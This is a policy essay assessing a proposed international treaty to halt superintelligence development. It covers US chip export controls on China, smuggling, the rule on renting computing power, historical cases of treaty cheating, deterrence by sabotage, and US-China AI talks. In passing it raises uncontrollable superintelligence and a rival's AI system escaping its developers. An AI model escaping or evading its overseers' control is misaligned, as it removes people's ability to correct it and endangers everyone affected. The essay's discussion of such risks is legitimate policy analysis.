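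China would probably take longer to gain the lead than the seven-month gap suggests, because catching up is easier than making new advances. Chinese developers can read American papers and, if Anthropic's accusations are right, train on the outputs of American models. If American frontier development stopped, they would have to make further advances themselves.

The objection also depends on what a government fears. If the main danger is a system that nobody can control, being first gives no protection, and each government has a reason to stop once it is sure that the others have stopped. Better inspections can provide that assurance. They cannot solve the problem if the main danger is a rival with a powerful system that it can control, because a government then gains by continuing whatever the others do.

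### What a coalition would control

The MIRI team replies that an agreement can work without every country, provided its members control the supply of chips. It wants the United States and China to join early, along with countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands that hold key parts of the supply chain. Members would not sell outsiders AI chips or the machines to make them, and would check that outsiders were not renting members' chips. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing, and poorer ones would get help with costs. Those that stayed out would face trade restrictions and, if they moved towards superintelligence, sabotage. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters.

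A country that does not join would still have the chips it already owns. The MIRI team expects this stock to shrink as chips break and become obsolete, but that would happen slowly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 220 faults in the processors or memory of Meta's 16,384 H100s over 54 days of training. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, the loss would be about 9 per cent a year, and 62 per cent of the stock would remain after five years. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the remaining chips could then do 150 times as much as the whole stock can today. Denying the country new chips would therefore hold it back for long only if research also slowed.

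The coalition also needs a way to act when one of its leading members is suspected of a violation. Under the treaty draft, the United States or China could block a surprise inspection. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a 15-member council approve inspections by majority vote. This would strengthen enforcement but give the United States and China more reason to refuse to sign.

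### Chip controls on China

The United States has tried to deny China advanced AI chips since October 2022, which makes its export controls the best available test of the coalition's main tool. The first rules restricted chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly. NVIDIA then sold China the H800, which exchanged data slowly enough to comply, until the government extended the rules to cover it a year later.

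The government has since changed its limits on chip sales to China several times. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let NVIDIA sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. If each matched an H100, as an H200 does in raw speed, they would have added about 80 per cent to the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. None had shipped by that date, and NVIDIA later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" as China builds its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). For now, China's own preferences may be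 limiting these sales as much as American law does.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to work from court cases, press reports and traders' claims. Even a small fraction of 140,000 chips would be enough to break a strict treaty. If a tenth of them were H100s in one building, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in two days.

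A Chinese company that can't buy a chip can rent one in another country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres built to sell computing to Chinese customers. Companies had good reason to think this was legal, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau even backed a bill to give it authority over such rentals.

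On November 16, 2026, the bureau released a rule against such rentals without waiting for the bill. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 15,840, so the limit works out as

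12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s.

At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips would take 38 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and just over a year to perform 10²⁵. The rule therefore leaves room for ordinary business use and a fairly small training run, but not for frontier training.

The bureau adds up capacity across data centres that share work, so splitting a run between two sites does not legally avoid the limit, though each operator may see only its own part of the run. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives suppliers a strong reason to ask, but the rule works poorly against a customer that hides its real owner.

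The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States. In March the Commerce Department had drafted a much broader rule that would have required American approval for AI chip purchases almost everywhere, in some cases with visits by US officials to the data centre, according to Capacity's *Washington* (2026). A coalition could similarly require countries that refuse to join to allow inspections in exchange for chips, but this would work only while those countries had no other source of good chips.

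The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major NVIDIA customer, shows how slowly the United States can act on a suspicion. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether Megaspeed had smuggled chips. According to Lau and colleagues' account of reporting in *The New York Times*, the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025, after NVIDIA's lawyers contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. In October 2026 the newspaper reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China's government rejects the claim. On November 23, about a year after the case moved to the Justice Department, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

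None of this proves that Megaspeed diverted chips. But the government had a named suspect, a friendly host country and a supplier under its own jurisdiction, and it still took more than a year to act. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in less time.

### Chinese chips and American bills

Controls also encourage the target country to make its own chips. A former congressman makes this argument in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He writes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, but gives no source.

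Even if they are right and each chip matched an H100, which is generous, Huawei would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year. That would be less than 4 per cent of the roughly 30 million the world would add in 2026 at the growth rate in Epoch AI's sales figures. The satellite comparison is also a little unfair, since European companies could already build satellites in 1998, while only ASML has brought an EUV machine to market. American controls have probably sped up China's efforts, but they have also blocked the equipment those efforts most need.

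Congress is close to tightening the controls. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by December 4, congressional leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to put three bills into the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as NVIDIA's Blackwell, a generation newer than the H200, and restrict remote access to such chips. Eastland gives the length of the ban as at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call it permanent.
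- The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then impose controls on foreign companies' sales to China. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines already there.
- The Chip Security Act would now accept inventory monitoring as an alternative to location checks on exported chips.

President Trump's policy is closer to a delay. He opposes selling Blackwell chips to China now, but suggested in November that sales might be possible in two or three years, once the chips are no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

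### Denial and delay

China has strong AI models despite the controls, which have done more to limit its computing power. The seven-month gap is short, and several Chinese companies publish the weights of models close to the frontier. But Chinese companies owned about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's main problem was the chip embargo, not money.

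No one knows how much of the delay the controls caused. American companies also had more capital and an earlier start, and Chinese companies could learn from their published work. For most of the period the controls were full of gaps, which buyers found within months and governments took years to close, so the record is a poor guide to what a well-enforced ban would do.

Delaying a rival by a few months helps a country that keeps developing AI, because it preserves a lead, but helps much less if the country has stopped, because the rival uses those months to catch up. Chinese companies have the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, which together could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days. A small fraction of them could do so within months. A coalition without China therefore could not enforce any of the limits proposed so far. A coalition with both China and the United States would face much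 weaker outsiders, none of which makes its own advanced chips at scale without help from a likely member. The MIRI team's reply is convincing for that coalition, provided that China and the United States can trust each other.

### Three states that hid forbidden work

Past arms-control agreements give some idea of how long a determined state can cheat before others find out.

| State | What it hid | For how long | What exposed it |
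|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, under the Versailles treaty | Aircraft production, military training and poison-gas tests in the Soviet Union | About four years, 1922–1926 | A company's memorandum, a newspaper and a speech in parliament |
| Soviet Union, under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention | Large-scale development and production of biological weapons | About 14 years, 1975–1989 | A defector, after an accident had raised suspicion |
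| Iraq, under nuclear inspections and then UN disarmament | Uranium enrichment; later, its biological weapons | About ten years for enrichment; four years under UN inspection for biological weapons | Defectors, surprise inspections and import records |

AI research could move to countries outside an agreement, much as German weapons work moved to the Soviet Union after the First World War. The Versailles treaty of 1919 banned Germany from having military aircraft, tanks and poison gas. Allied inspectors could search factories in Germany but not in the Soviet Union, which had not signed the treaty. Ian Ona Johnson's *Faustian Bargain* (2021) describes how the German army paid the aircraft company Junkers to build planes near Moscow, and later ran a flying school at Lipetsk and a tank school near Kazan. Junkers lost money and fell out with the army, and its complaint reached members of the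 German parliament. The *Manchester Guardian* published the story in December 1926, and the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann denounced the arrangement in parliament. The government fell the next day, but the work continued until Hitler ended it in 1933. The Allies knew of the violation but did little, and their inspectors left Germany a few weeks after the scandal.

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme at home, under a treaty that provided for no inspections. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an officially civilian network of institutes. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin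 admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Matthew Meselson and colleagues began visiting the city that year, and their paper *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Tens of thousands of people had worked in the programme, so a large staff does not guarantee that a secret will get out early in a closed society.

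Iraq hid its weapons work from inspectors who were already in the country. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists enriched uranium elsewhere. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers. That June, using information from a defector, they caught Iraqi trucks carrying away enrichment equipment, while guards fired warning shots. The biological weapons programme took longer to uncover. UN inspectors noticed that Iraq had imported much more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. Sales of computer memory could reveal missing AI chips in a similar way. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological weapons, and it disclosed much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the programmes, defected in August.

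The Iraqi case ended in the opposite error. Iraq had destroyed its stocks of these weapons in 1991, mostly in secret, and could not prove it. Inspectors who returned in late 2002 found no active programme, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and they found none either. A state that had deleted a dangerous AI model would have the same difficulty proving it.

Insiders helped to expose all three programmes, which supports the treaty draft's emphasis on whistleblowers. But each programme stayed secret for at least four years, and a state with a hidden cluster might need less than a year to train a dangerous model. An AI agreement would need inspectors with powers similar to those they had in Iraq after 1991, which Iraq accepted only after losing a war.

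### Companies and researchers who move

Controls can also push work abroad, since a company can move its headquarters fairly easily. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Within days China's Commerce Ministry announced a review of whether the sale broke its export rules, so the move had not put the company beyond Beijing's reach. The American rule on rented chips depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, so a company that moved both headquarters out of China would pass, although shipments to Singapore now usually need a licence anyway.

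Large frontier laboratories are less mobile than researchers because they need enormous data centres. A laboratory that left the United States to escape a halt would need chips that the US government could withhold. Researchers need only a visa to move, and the MIRI team fears that even a few of them could greatly help an outside country.

The team would therefore have members apply the treaty's research restrictions to their own citizens and companies anywhere in the world, and arrest people who broke them. The United States did something similar in October 2022, when it barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence. Several companies quickly withdrew American staff. The rule worked well on people who wanted to keep their American citizenship and return home, but the treaty's restrictions would work less well on someone who was willing to change nationality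 or had never been a citizen of a member state.

### Threats of force

If sanctions failed, the treaty would allow members to use cyberattacks and then to seize or disable hardware. The MIRI team mentions North Korea and Iran as precedents, but neither is reassuring. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb three years later, and has kept its weapons despite heavy sanctions since. In Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, but engineers soon replaced them. According to the annotated treaty draft, the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. That record is a success in controlling nuclear weapons, but it would not be enough for AI if, as the MIRI team believes, a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone.

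An attack can also make a state try harder. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Unclear Physics* (2016) that Iraq had only been drifting towards a bomb until then, and that the attack led it to start a secret programme with far more money. A government whose data centre had been bombed might likewise spread its remaining chips among smaller sites.

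Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could keep rival powers from rushing to build superintelligence, even without a treaty. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Data centres are easier targets than buried enrichment plants, and a state cut off from the chip supply could not quickly replace its losses. For deterrence to work, each side has to detect the other's project in time, and both have to know what would trigger an attack. Otherwise a government might bomb an ordinary data centre, or wait until someone had already copied the weights.

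A threat to attack a data centre is believable when made against a small state. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so attacking a data centre in either country could start a war as terrible as the danger the attack was meant to prevent. An agreement between those two rests mainly on each believing that the other also wants to avoid that danger.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

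The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they published nearly identical statements promising a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a further exchange in the autumn, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" does not mean the two sides were discussing the kind of system the treaty would ban.

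Before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This seems to go further than a 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

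China and the United States take different public positions on wider controls. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the official account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported. Bessent added that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Xi sounds more favourable to an agreement, but China gives up little by saying so while the United States is refusing one, and he has not publicly offered to admit inspectors.

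The dispute over chips makes the talks harder. The rule on rented computing took effect on the day the presidents met, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the meeting produced no major breakthrough. Washington could offer to loosen its chip controls in return for inspections, but that offer loses value as Huawei makes more chips. The controls also give Beijing a reason to suspect that any limit on computing is meant to keep China behind.

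The MIRI team's plan starts with openness and confidence-building and leaves binding limits for later. A channel for reporting incidents and shared testing methods would fit that first stage. They would also be useful without a treaty, since a government is less likely to treat a rival's escaped AI system as an attack if it quickly learns that the escape was an accident.
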